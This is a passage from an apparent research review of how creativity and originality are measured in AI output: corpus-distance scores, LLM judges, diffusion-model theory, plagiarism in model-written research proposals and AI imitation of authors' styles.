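Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar split when they pooled five earlier datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader they trained a small model to predict which of two stories they would prefer from features such as sentence length, coherence and swings of emotion. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly non-experts, favoured readable prose with a rich surface. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and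 the emotional course of the story.

The experts and the lay readers judged different texts, which weakens this evidence. Critics read stories by *New Yorker* authors and an established novelist, while lay readers mostly read work by amateurs, so some of the difference in taste could come from the texts. Ismayilzada and colleagues avoided this problem by giving experts and lay readers the same stories, but their expert panel was very small, with two graduate students.

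Tutone's participants were mostly not literary experts, and they rated forum posts. The professional writers in *Death of the Novel(ty)* were looking for the kind of phrasing that a phrase count can detect, so it would be odd if the two groups had shown the same link.

The length of the text being judged also matters. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, each passage of about 400 words contained about six expressions that at least one writer found creative. At eight words each, these make up about an eighth of the text. The Creativity Index averages over every word, so most of a story's score depends on how many stock phrases appear in the prose between these expressions. But a reader may well forget that prose and remember two or three striking lines.

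Averaging doesn't completely remove the signal, at least for experts. The same researchers analysed 450 comparisons in which experts judged two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. The larger an imitation's lead in the Creativity Index, the more likely experts were to prefer it, with an odds ratio of 1.66 per standard deviation. This is passage-level evidence that the index is somewhat related to expert taste, so the choice of readers probably explains part of Tutone's null result.

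### When a language model can stand in for readers

Expert readers are slow and expensive, and the writers who served as readers for *Death of the Novel(ty)* earned about $100 per batch of ten passages, so researchers would like to use an LLM judge. Results so far are mixed, and the failures have identifiable causes.

The clearest failure is in Tutone and colleagues, who used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, as the judge. It gave all 100 model stories full marks for creativity. The human stories averaged 4.90 out of 5, so the creativity scores hardly distinguished any of the stories, though Tutone and colleagues call the result a bias towards machine-written text. The instructions may be partly responsible. They told the judge to award 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, and nearly any competent story contains clear evidence of some creativity. Bias shows more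 clearly in the novelty scores, where the judge gave model stories 4.90 and human stories 4.20, while readers gave them 3.18 and 3.03.

Among the human stories alone, the judge's ranking agreed only weakly with the readers' on creativity (0.23) and hardly at all on surprise (0.01).

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, the problem was instead a fixed pass mark applied to a harsh judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a detailed scoring guide. The judge's average ratings of the human and model plots differed by about one standard deviation, which is a useful signal. But when a plot counted as creative only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, just 3 of 300 plots passed, and accuracy fell to 51%. The pass mark discarded most of the information in the ratings, and ranking the plots would probably have worked much better.

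It was also unstable. The researchers ran it three times on the same 20 problem-solving cases. It gave the same verdict every time in only eight cases, and was right in only three of those. When the question was changed from whether a solution was conventional to whether it was unconventional, it gave contradictory answers in about 20% of cases. On research papers, its ratings correlated only weakly with reviewers' ratings.

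In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, the judges had a harder and more specific task. They read a passage and listed the expressions they thought were novel, or the ones that didn't fit, and the researchers compared these lists with the writers'. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a judge scores well by finding what the writers marked without listing much else. GPT-5, shown a few examples first, scored about 41 on novel expressions and about 14 on expressions that didn't fit, compared with 10 and 2 respectively for random selection. Claude and Gemini models did about as well, and smaller models the researchers had trained on the writers' ratings did worse.

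A score of 41 may be respectable, since two writers rarely marked the same phrase. The score of 14 is more worrying, because a judge that finds novel phrases but misses phrases that don't fit will tend to reward rare text that makes no sense.

The density of novel expressions that GPT-5 listed also predicted which of two passages experts preferred, with an odds ratio of 1.88 per standard deviation, compared with 1.66 for the Creativity Index. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 aligns better with experts than the index does, but the evidence for a difference is weak. When they put both scores in one statistical model, neither had a clear effect of its own. The number of misfits GPT-5 found did not predict the experts' choices, but in a separate set of 450 comparisons, members of the public were less likely to prefer passages with more misfits.

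High agreement among LLM judges does not show that they agree with people. The three LLM judges that Ismayilzada and colleagues used agreed with one another on creativity and related qualities at 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.43 to 0.71 among lay readers. Like the lay readers, but unlike the experts, the judges preferred the model stories. Judges that share a preference for long, elaborate sentences will agree closely while making the same mistakes.

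The natural benchmark for models' ratings is how well people agree with each other. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes an early test in which the ratings of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had almost no correlation with those of literary experts. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.41. In a later study of the psychological depth of stories, people agreed much better, at 0.72, and models' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.51 on average. The correlation was highest for empathy, at 0.68.

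Gemini 3 Flash, a more recent judge, has passed this kind of test. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people rated 200 stories on four criteria drawn from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov, such as whether the story is complete and whether its events follow logically. Gemini's ratings correlated with the median of the three human ratings at 0.44 on average, while one person's ratings correlated with the median of the other two at 0.40. Two smaller open models built for judging reached only 0.25 and 0.30. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the median of three ratings is a steadier target than the median of two, so it is safer to say that Gemini agreed with the readers about as well as another person would.

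The same standard makes sense for creativity. A judge is usable if it agrees with the relevant readers about as well as they agree with one another, on the same sort of text and the same question. Its ratings also have to vary enough to distinguish one text from another, and they should stay stable when the question is rerun or reworded. Since judges can favour machine prose, a judge has to pass these checks on the human texts and the model texts separately. Otherwise, one that can only tell the two kinds apart may look accurate on a mixed sample. Gemini's result meets the first requirement for story structure. People agree more easily on whether a story is complete than on whether it is creative, so a researcher who wants to use Gemini to judge creativity would have to collect human ratings and test it again.

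## What goes wrong when originality is equated with distance from a corpus?

Readers agree only loosely with scores based on a reference corpus, partly because a text can be far from the corpus without being original. Lu and colleagues base their Creativity Index on psychologists' definition of originality, the statistical rarity of a response or idea. But psychologists count how many people gave the same answer to the same question, while the index searches the web for runs of five or more words, which can be rare there for many reasons.

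### New sentences are easy to make

*Is "Generative Search" Actually "Plagiarism Search"*, a blog post from the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, asks whether people have already written every possible sentence. A rough count shows that they can't have. If 20 words could plausibly come next at every point in a sentence, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, plausible sequences of ten words.

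One of the corpora used in *Death of the Novel(ty)* has 4.2 trillion tokens. Each ten-word sequence starts at a token, so the corpus contains at most 4.2 trillion of them, even if none repeat. It must therefore miss at least 59% of the roughly 10.2 trillion plausible ten-word sequences. There are about 4,100 trillion plausible twelve-word sequences, and it must miss about 99.9% of those.

The figure of 20 is only a guess, but a smaller one just makes the necessary sequences a little longer.

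| Plausible next words | Longest run the corpus could cover completely | Minimum share missing, one word longer | Minimum share missing, three words longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 words | 59% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 12 words | 58% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 18 words | 78% | 99.1% |

People and models tend to use more likely words, so their writing overlaps with a corpus more than a random plausible sequence would. Even so, 93% of the ten-token phrases that the largest Pythia model wrote did not appear in its training corpus.

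A very simple program could do as well. Using one sentence about a kitchen, with ten words left blank and a list of 20 words for each blank, it could print 10 trillion different sentences. At least 59% of them would be missing from the corpus, and nearly all would be dull.

### New images from imperfect learning

A model's output can also be far from its training data because of the model's limits. The clearest evidence comes from diffusion models, which many image generators use. During training, software adds random noise to each image in small steps until only static remains, and the model learns to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from fresh static and removes noise until an image appears.

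Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe what a model that learned this task perfectly would do. At each step it would change the noisy picture x according to

direction = Σ wᵢ (s·yᵢ − x) / (1 − s²)

The sum runs over the training images yᵢ. The number s is the share of the original image that survives at that level of noise, so it rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. The weight wᵢ is the probability that x began as training image yᵢ, and it is larger when x is closer to s·yᵢ. Each training image pulls the picture towards itself, and the most likely one has the most weight. As the picture moves towards that image, its weight grows and the pull strengthens, until the picture becomes a copy of one training image.

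Real diffusion models usually produce new images, so something must stop them from learning the task perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli propose two limits of convolutional networks, a common type of image network. The first is locality, meaning the change to each pixel depends only on a small window around it. The second is equivariance, meaning the network responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers had long regarded both as limitations and had not connected them with creativity.

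With equivariance alone, the model could only produce shifted copies of training images. With locality as well, it pulls each window of the picture towards a patch from somewhere in the training set, and distant windows can end up with patches from different images. The resulting mosaic may look like none of the images it came from.

In the simplest example, the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image. A perfect learner could produce only those two. A learner with windows of 3 × 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size.

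To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained convolutional networks on small pictures of digits, clothes, objects and faces. They measured how wide the window was at each stage of noise removal and used those widths in their formula. Then they gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for no relation, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and the type of picture.

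The formula worked less well on a network with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. The median for that network was 0.77 over 100 pictures, compared with 0.48 for the perfect learner's copies.

The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. In the last stages the window is less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture turns into a leg or an arm regardless of how many the picture already has. The same process therefore produces both good new images and malformed ones, and neither kind appears in the training set. Kamb and Ganguli attribute any originality in these models to a "failure" to reach their training goal.

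### Replies to the theory

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) dispute where the limits come from. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, they found similar locality in the best possible linear denoiser, a much simpler system that isn't a convolutional network, and traced it to correlations between pixels in the training images. The pattern of locality was drastically different on specialised collections of images. A formula built on this idea matched a trained network better than earlier hand-designed formulas did.

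Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither locality nor the data is enough to explain the results. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started each from the same random noise. The standard version produced fairly realistic new faces. A version with a larger window mostly copied the training photographs, and one with a smaller window produced badly distorted faces. A fourth version, with the standard window but fewer internal channels, produced blurred faces.

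In this experiment, a distance score would probably separate the copies from everything else. But it could not distinguish a plausible new face from a distorted one, and it could easily rank the distorted one higher.

In *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to models that build pictures from a small set of discrete tokens. Their formula weights each training patch by how many of its tokens differ from the noisy patch. With eight possible tokens, the formula and a trained network agreed on the most likely token 92% of the time for 3 × 3 windows and 82% for 7 × 7 windows. The researchers say that creativity is "not a failure to learn the data" but a consequence of how the model works and is designed.

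The disagreement over the word "failure" is partly about which goal matters. The training objective rewards a model for reproducing a finite set of images, while the developer wants new images of the same kind. A model can miss the first goal and achieve the second, which is presumably why people find these models useful. But it can also miss both, and we can't tell which has happened from how far its images are from the training set.

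Nobody has extended the theory to the language models behind chatbots, which rely heavily on attention, but the first step of the argument carries over. Once the opening words of a passage occur in only one training document, a model that fitted its corpus perfectly would have to continue that document word for word. New sentences therefore also depend on an imperfect fit, which can come from a weak model as well as from a good one that has learned general patterns.

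### Images that depend on no single source

Output can also be hard to trace because the training set is very large. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this by removing training data and checking whether a generated image changed. They built each model from many components, each trained on a different part of the data, so they could remove a training image's influence by switching off the components trained on it, without retraining the model.

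They trained 24 such models on between 256 and 162,770 images. For each generated picture, they recorded the largest change from removing one image, or all the images of one person or by one artist, from the training set. This change shrank as the training sets grew. They found the same decline in a smaller experiment with 1,282 models, most of which they retrained from scratch with one image left out.

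Similarity also became a worse guide to a picture's source as the training set grew. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one generated picture was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's work, the model produced a significantly different picture. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged.

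In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford suggests that "these models are creative" and do more than copy what they are fed, but this doesn't follow from the experiment. Dai and Gifford conjecture that removing one source changes little because many other training images contain the same features. If so, the most commonplace outputs should be the hardest to attribute to a source, as "time is a river" would be in a language model.

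Dai and Gifford mostly removed one image, person or artist at a time. They found the same decline when they randomly removed about one in 96 of the images. A picture could still depend heavily on a larger group of related images, though. They also note that models trained on about a billion images still produce near-copies, at a rate of around one in a million. According to MIT, whether the decline also occurs in large language models is an open question.

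### The corpus decides the score

The same text can get very different scores on different corpora. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu et al.) scored film plots against samples of two corpora, the Pile and Dolma. With a minimum match length of five words, human plots scored 0.65 against the Pile sample and 0.48 against the Dolma sample, while model plots scored 0.47 and 0.26. Comparing model plots scored against the Pile sample with human plots scored against the Dolma sample would show almost no difference.

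Adding documents to a corpus can only lower an originality score based on exact matches, so the size of the corpus matters a great deal. Yet the size can be unclear. Lu and colleagues base their Creativity Index on the RedPajama corpus, and they put its size at 900 million documents in the main text of their paper but 100 billion in the appendix.

Secret training data can inflate a model's originality score, so the researchers scored GPT-4 against a corpus written by three open models. Human novels scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4's, but the design made this result likely, because the researchers chose the corpus expecting models trained on similar data to resemble one another more than they resemble people. A corpus of chatbot prose is also a strange standard for originality, since a writer could score well just by not sounding like a chatbot.

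Even after the team removed copies of a famous work from the corpus, imitations of it could remain. The researchers gave sample verdicts to the language model that checked for copies. One sample page is a parody of *The Old Man and the Sea* that begins "He was an old man who fished alone in a" and continues with a lobster boat off Maine. It is labeled as not a copy, so it would stay in the corpus unless the page also named Ernest Hemingway or the book. Each of those ten words in Hemingway's opening would then score 2 instead of 8, although he wrote them first.

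The index doesn't use dates, so the more closely other people imitate a writer's work, the lower its originality score. Kant, by contrast, thought that works of genius should serve as a standard for others.

Publication dates also complicate comparisons between periods. Classic novels scored 13.8% higher than novels published in 2023, which Lu and colleagues tentatively attribute to richer language and more complex themes. But the classics needed the removals, which can only raise a score, while the 2023 novels came out after the corpus was collected. Old-fashioned wording may also be rarer on the modern web, which would raise the classics' scores.

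Pages written by AI make the choice of date harder still. The GDELT Project counted a match as evidence of copying from people only if the matching page existed before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A later page might have been written by a chatbot, in which case the match may show only that similar models produce similar sentences.

Phrases that chatbots use often are more common in recent crawls of the web, so a model's originality score can fall from one year to the next even if the model hasn't changed. People who use the same phrases also score lower. A researcher can avoid this by using only pages from before 2022, but then almost any detailed account of a later event will look new.

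### Which writing scores well

Some kinds of writing depend on familiar wording. A fairy tale may open with "Once upon a time there was a" and close with "and they all lived happily ever after". In an otherwise new 100-word tale, these two seven-word phrases would lower the Creativity Index from 8 to 7.58. This is a small penalty, but a ballad, a prayer or a legal contract may consist largely of stock phrases. Homer, Kant's example of genius, reused whole lines throughout the epics.

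Distance from a corpus can also overstate originality. If people have passed on a traditional tale only by word of mouth and nobody has put it online, a word-for-word transcript of it will score as completely original. The same happens with languages that are rare in the corpus. RedPajama is an English collection, so a plagiarised story in Faroese could score as almost completely original.

Rare names also raise scores, because if a name is not in the corpus, neither is any run of words that contains it. If every fifth word of a story were an invented name, no match could be longer than four words. The Creativity Index does not count matches that short, so the story would get the maximum score however stale the rest was. Ordinary fiction has far fewer names, but an unusual name or subject still gives a writer an advantage over one who chooses a common name such as Tom or a common subject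 such as a trip to the shops.

### Treating a low score as a sign of AI

Lu and colleagues also propose using the Creativity Index to detect machine-written text, treating a low score as a sign that a machine wrote it. They judged detectors by the probability that a random human text scores above a random machine text. By this measure, the index beat DetectGPT, the strongest earlier detector that needs no training, by 30.2%. It also beat Ghostbuster, a detector trained on thousands of ChatGPT texts, in five of six types of writing.

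The results are impressive, but they don't show that the index is safe to use on ordinary people's writing. The researchers deliberately chose high-quality human texts, including published novels, popular poems, famous speeches and professional news articles. They acknowledge that some human writing is "mediocre, tedious and unoriginal", yet one use they have in mind for the index is policing students' coursework.

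If originality is measured as distance from a corpus, a student who writes plainly or a second-language writer who relies on learned phrases will probably score lower than a novelist. Scores vary widely even among popular novelists, as the gap between *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* showed.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 students have a chatbot write their essays, and a detector catches 80 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest students. That is 45 honest students, or 36% of everyone flagged. A student who knows how the index works could also try to avoid detection by asking the chatbot for a story full of strange names.

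A detector could also give an essay a score of zero because its search finds a copy that the student posted online. Lu and colleagues removed such copies when they knew that a person had written the text, but a teacher who suspects a student can't assume that.

### Where the measure works

Corpus scores are more useful when a researcher compares texts of the same genre on the same corpus. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* scored its film plots against both corpora over four ranges of phrase length. The human plots scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.22. These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers left out well-known films to avoid plots that were already online. Within fiction, professional writers were also more likely to judge a phrase creative if its wording was rare.

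The scores are most reliable as a test for copying, because new sentences are so easy to make that a long match is very unlikely to be an accident. In an example from the GDELT Project, the author asked a search engine how to care for peace lilies and recognised parts of the AI-written summary. The summary is about 170 words long (the post says 272), and by the author's count only 12 words differed from pages already on the web.

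One run of 36 words exactly matched text on a page from July 2022. Even if only five words were plausible at each point, about 15 trillion trillion sequences of that length would be possible. The summary also kept oddities from its sources, calling the plant "her" and leaving a temperature in Celsius for a user in the United States.

This is strong evidence that the text was copied, but not that the model had memorised it, since the search engine may have supplied the pages along with the question. The author checked this summary because it looked familiar, so it doesn't show how often search tools copy.

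## Can the wording be new and the idea old?

A text that shares no long passage with earlier work can still contain a copied idea. Research proposals are a good test case because most of their value lies in the method, and two people can describe the same method without sharing a sentence.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, examined 50 research documents written by language models. Fourteen were showcase examples from other teams: four proposals from a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments and writes them up. Gupta and Pruthi produced the other 36 with Si's software, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The software retrieves papers on a topic, generates hundreds of ideas, removes near-duplicates, expands the rest into proposals and holds a tournament to find the best. It then searches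 for similar papers and discards any proposal the model considers substantially the same as one of them.

Thirteen experts scored the 50 documents from 1 to 5 for similarity to earlier work. A 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it combined two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi count both as plagiarism, and they emailed the earlier papers' authors to check each case. Seven documents kept a 5 and five kept a 4, so 12 of the 50 (24%) counted as plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors in six more cases, and including those raises the figure to 36%.

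One of Si's showcase proposals is titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its "resonance graph" corresponds to the weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected) in an earlier paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues. The rest of the method corresponds too, and Lin's team confirmed the match. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, did not find the source of this proposal or of any of the other eleven.

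### Why the instructions mattered

Experts had already reviewed the resonance proposal in Si's experiment, where they rated a shuffled mixture of human and model proposals. They gave the model's proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84 (Li and Chen 2026, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*). The reviewers did not notice Lin's paper, but they had no reason to look for it. People rating novelty compare a proposal with the work they remember, while people looking for its source search the literature.

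Gupta and Pruthi's instructions were heavily loaded, though. They told the experts that they expected to find plagiarism, and suggested they think, "Let me find the original paper to prove this point". This seems to have led to some false accusations. Judging by the published scores, the researchers who wrote the earlier papers ruled on 18 cases and lowered six of them to a 2 or a 3. If they had also rejected a third of the six unconfirmed cases, the total would be about 32%. Those researchers are hardly neutral either, since people easily see their own ideas in other people's work, but Gupta and Pruthi published the cases so that readers can check them.

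The 24% comes from only 50 documents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The experts came from the researchers' own professional networks. Each expert chose three of five new proposals to score, and may have picked the ones that looked familiar. The new proposals all concerned language technology. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

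The study's biggest gap is the lack of human-written documents for comparison. People write derivative proposals too. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* took part of its test set from human-written conference submissions whose reviewers mostly disputed their originality. The same suspicious experts might also have found sources for 24% of doctoral students' proposals, so the study can't show that models plagiarise more than people do. It does show that a proposal containing somebody else's method can get past a plagiarism filter and a panel of experts.

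### Why software misses the source

To test detectors on a larger sample, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write proposals that were disguised versions of 480 published papers, then checked how often two models identified the proposals as copies.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
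| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Finding the right paper is the harder part of detecting a disguised copy, presumably because a search for an invented term such as "resonance graph" returns the wrong papers. On a subset of 36 disguised proposals, Turnitin and the literature search tool OpenScholar both failed every time. But all the proposals in the test were copies, so it could not reveal false alarms, and a program that called everything a copy would have scored 100%.

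Nobody knows how the matching methods got into the proposals. They may have come from the training data or from papers that Si's software retrieved and put in the prompt, or the model may sometimes have arrived at a known method independently. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) uses "automated plagiarism" to mean misattribution that arises from the way models generate text, whatever the researcher intends. It argues that because models reproduce some training text word for word, we should expect them to reproduce ideas too. That is plausible, but word-for-word copying is only indirect evidence that models copy ideas.

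### Who decides whether a research idea is new?

Expert ratings are the usual standard, but they are slow and noisy. Li and Chen note that the experts in Si's experiment agreed on only 56.1% of rankings, compared with 66.0% and 71.9% for reviewers of complete papers at two machine-learning conferences. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a computer science professor took about five hours to compare 30 pairs of ideas.

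LLM judges do well on some tests. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. However, GPT-6 Astra had also generated all 72 ideas, so the test can't show whether it favours machine-written ideas over human ones.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such a preference in older AI judges in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They gave models the puzzle behind a scientist's recent paper and asked for hypotheses. On a scale of 1 to 9, DeepSeek-R1 rated the models' hypotheses 7.30 for novelty on average and the scientists' own 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them 6.67 and 4.36.

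More than 5,000 of the scientists also rated models' hypotheses about their own papers. No LLM judge's ratings correlated with theirs above 0.35 on any quality. When the researchers used n-gram novelty, perplexity or distance in meaning to pick the more novel of two hypotheses, the choice matched the scientist's about half the time. A small model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better, matching 69% of the time for biology. So an automatic judge can learn some of what experts mean by novelty, but phrase counts and off-the-shelf embeddings mostly don't measure it.

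*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested how well models judge the novelty of 1,381 research ideas that experts had assessed. The models often reasoned much as the experts did but gave inaccurate novelty scores. As in other judging tasks, a model's verdict also depends on how the question is worded. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, deleting one sentence about conference reviewers from the question changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs.

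In the same study, giving judges five related abstracts to check an idea against helped some of them but made little difference to most. One judge had correctly rated a combination of two concepts as new, but after receiving separate papers on each concept, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Another had correctly identified an idea as a mixture of known parts, but rated it novel after receiving five abstracts, none of which contained the whole mixture. A newer model with unlimited web searches scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 with just the five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost.

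### Rewarding an idea for hiding its sources

A judge that sees only the final text can't tell whether the writer checked a claim against the literature. Li and Chen argue that it can therefore reward a text for leaving out prior work and penalise one for citing it. In a pilot, they compared a method that had to cite its sources with one that revised ideas without looking anything up. The judge counted the citations against the first method, complaining that its main hypothesis "is already reported by The Distillation Game (2026), which B cites itself". It credited the second method's bolder, unchecked claims as novel. The pilot had only three starting ideas, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

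Li and Chen's larger test had 26 pairs, each comparing the next version of an idea that its human authors had actually carried out with a model's quick rewrite of the same starting idea. A judge that saw only the texts called the human version more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite in 3, and was inconsistent on the rest. When the judge could search the literature for each claim, the split narrowed to 13 against 9. Li and Chen attribute this to the human version's specific claims lying in a crowded field, where a search found similar work, while several of the rewrite's claims were too general to match anything and so went unchallenged.

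The sample is too small to be sure that searching made the judge worse, and a version that people carried out is not necessarily the more novel one. Still, the mechanism is convincing. "We will adapt the training signal to the learner" is hard to refute with any one paper, while a precise formula is easy to find if it exists. Li and Chen want judges to record a claim that matches nothing as unsupported. This would stop vague claims from earning credit, but a truly new claim also matches nothing, so judges would also have to assess how specific each claim is.

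### Are models' research ideas less original than people's?

Albalak and colleagues write that studies find model-generated research ideas less original than human ones, but two of the studies they cite don't measure this directly. In Bao's study, scientists rated the models' hypotheses but not their own, and the other study compares types of idea. Direct comparisons have found model-generated ideas both less and more original than human ones.

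| Study | Model's ideas | Human ideas | What human raters decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Proposals that won a tournament | Proposals that researchers wrote for the study | Model's more novel, 5.64 against 4.84 |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Best of five research questions by GPT-5.5 | The question behind a published paper | Human question less obvious in 78% of 50 pairs for one expert, 56% for the other |
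| *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* | One attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Abstracts of top-rated conference papers | Human idea more novel in all 30 pairs |
| *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* | Ideas by several models, which raters also judged as investments | Ideas by people on the same task | Models' more original |

People did better than the models when their ideas came from published papers, and worse when researchers had recruited them to produce ideas on request. There are only four studies, but they suggest that the result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. The comparison of 30 pairs was especially uneven because the researchers deliberately chose an older model and gave it one try with no access to the literature. The result for models in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) may also be weak evidence about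 research, where a rater has to know the field.

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) had experts and two LLM judges compare 50 pairs of questions, each with one question from a human and one from GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged GPT-5.5's question less obvious in 82% of pairs and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 52%, while the experts mostly chose the human question. The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were small changes to a background paper, phrased like gaps in the literature.

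The published authors' questions were closer in meaning to the background papers (an average embedding similarity of 0.61) than any model's were (0.55 to 0.60), so a score based on embedding distance would have wrongly rated the models' narrower questions as slightly more novel. But when the researchers asked Gemini how closely each question stuck to one source, it rated the models' questions as more source-bound than the human ones. Gemini could apparently detect this weakness, but its novelty ratings didn't reflect it.

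Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared models' ideas with those in 11,683 published papers. They reconstructed the handful of earlier papers behind each paper and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same earlier work. Connecting separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Merging existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'.

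The prompt probably accounts for some of this difference, because it asked the models to identify gaps across several papers, which encourages them to connect those papers. The combinations weren't necessarily shallow either, since the automatic labeller flagged only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as superficial stitching. But a model that usually combines nearby papers will produce many proposals that are hard to classify as either a new synthesis or a borrowed one.

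### A new passage in someone else's voice

In fiction, a writer can borrow another writer's voice without copying any sentences. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had three chatbots imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words, and had students and recent graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes do the same. Each imitator received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in one real passage. Then 28 of these trained writers and 516 general readers compared human and machine imitations without knowing which was which.

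At first, the trained writers strongly preferred the human imitations. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate. The median cost was $81 per author. After fine-tuning, the trained writers chose the model's passage as closer to the author's style about 74% of the time and as better written about 58% of the time. For general readers, the figures were 80% and 70%.

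Chakrabarty and colleagues report that no passage reproduced the training text word for word. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and scores its length relative to the texts. Identical texts score 1, and their scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.23. Some overlap is unavoidable, because any two English passages contain "the" and "and" in a similar order. But a low score for a whole passage doesn't rule out a copied sentence, since copying 20 words in a 450-word passage would add at most about 0.04.

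The passages were derivative by design, even if every sentence was new, because both the style and the events came from the author. The human imitators had the same assignment, so this was a result of the task rather than of using AI. Readers judged closeness to the author and quality of writing but not originality, and the closer an imitation is to the author, the less original it is.

US copyright law protects an author's expression but not style, so low overlap with the books would help a developer whom an author accuses of producing copies. It would not help against Chakrabarty and colleagues' objection that the developer copied whole books to train the model and that readers may buy its imitations instead of the authors' work.

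### Missed sources and shared commonplaces

A test that compares ideas can miss a disguised source or mistake a common idea for copying, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Si's software compares each proposal with the ten most similar papers it finds. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of pairs that merely share a topic, and these mistakes are independent, an original proposal has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Comparing each proposal with 100 papers would make the true source of a copied idea more likely to be included, but would raise an original proposal's chance of a false alarm to 95%.

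The actual filter discarded only about 1% of proposals, so it can't have raised many false alarms. But it missed a lot of copying, which the researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed in 7 of the 36 new proposals that got through. The suspicious experts accused too often, and the same researchers rejected about a third of the accusations they ruled on.

The level of detail matters as much as the number of comparisons. "Estimate a model's uncertainty by comparing several of its answers" describes the resonance proposal, Lin's paper and a great many others. A description of the proposal that included every formula might not fit even Lin's paper. Gupta and Pruthi's top score avoids this problem fairly well, because it requires a step-by-step match with one or two named papers, and a common idea would match dozens. Their score of 4, for a mixture of two or three papers, is much harder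 to apply, because good research often combines earlier work in the same way.

An idea that dozens of unrelated papers share probably belongs to no one, but it isn't new, so a novelty check should flag it even though a plagiarism check should not.

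## How is it established that a machine-made proof is new?

A theorem is easier to compare with earlier work than a research proposal is, because it has an exact statement. Once mathematicians or AI systems have written its proof in Lean, a formal language, a small program can confirm that every step follows from the axioms. This establishes appropriateness, at least in the narrow sense that a proof does its job if it is correct.

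A proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem is new. It would accept another proof of Pythagoras's theorem just as it would accept the first proof of a previously unknown result. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, distinguishes correctness from novelty throughout. It adds that a checked proof may not answer the question asked, because the formal statement may differ from the original one.

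### What "open" means

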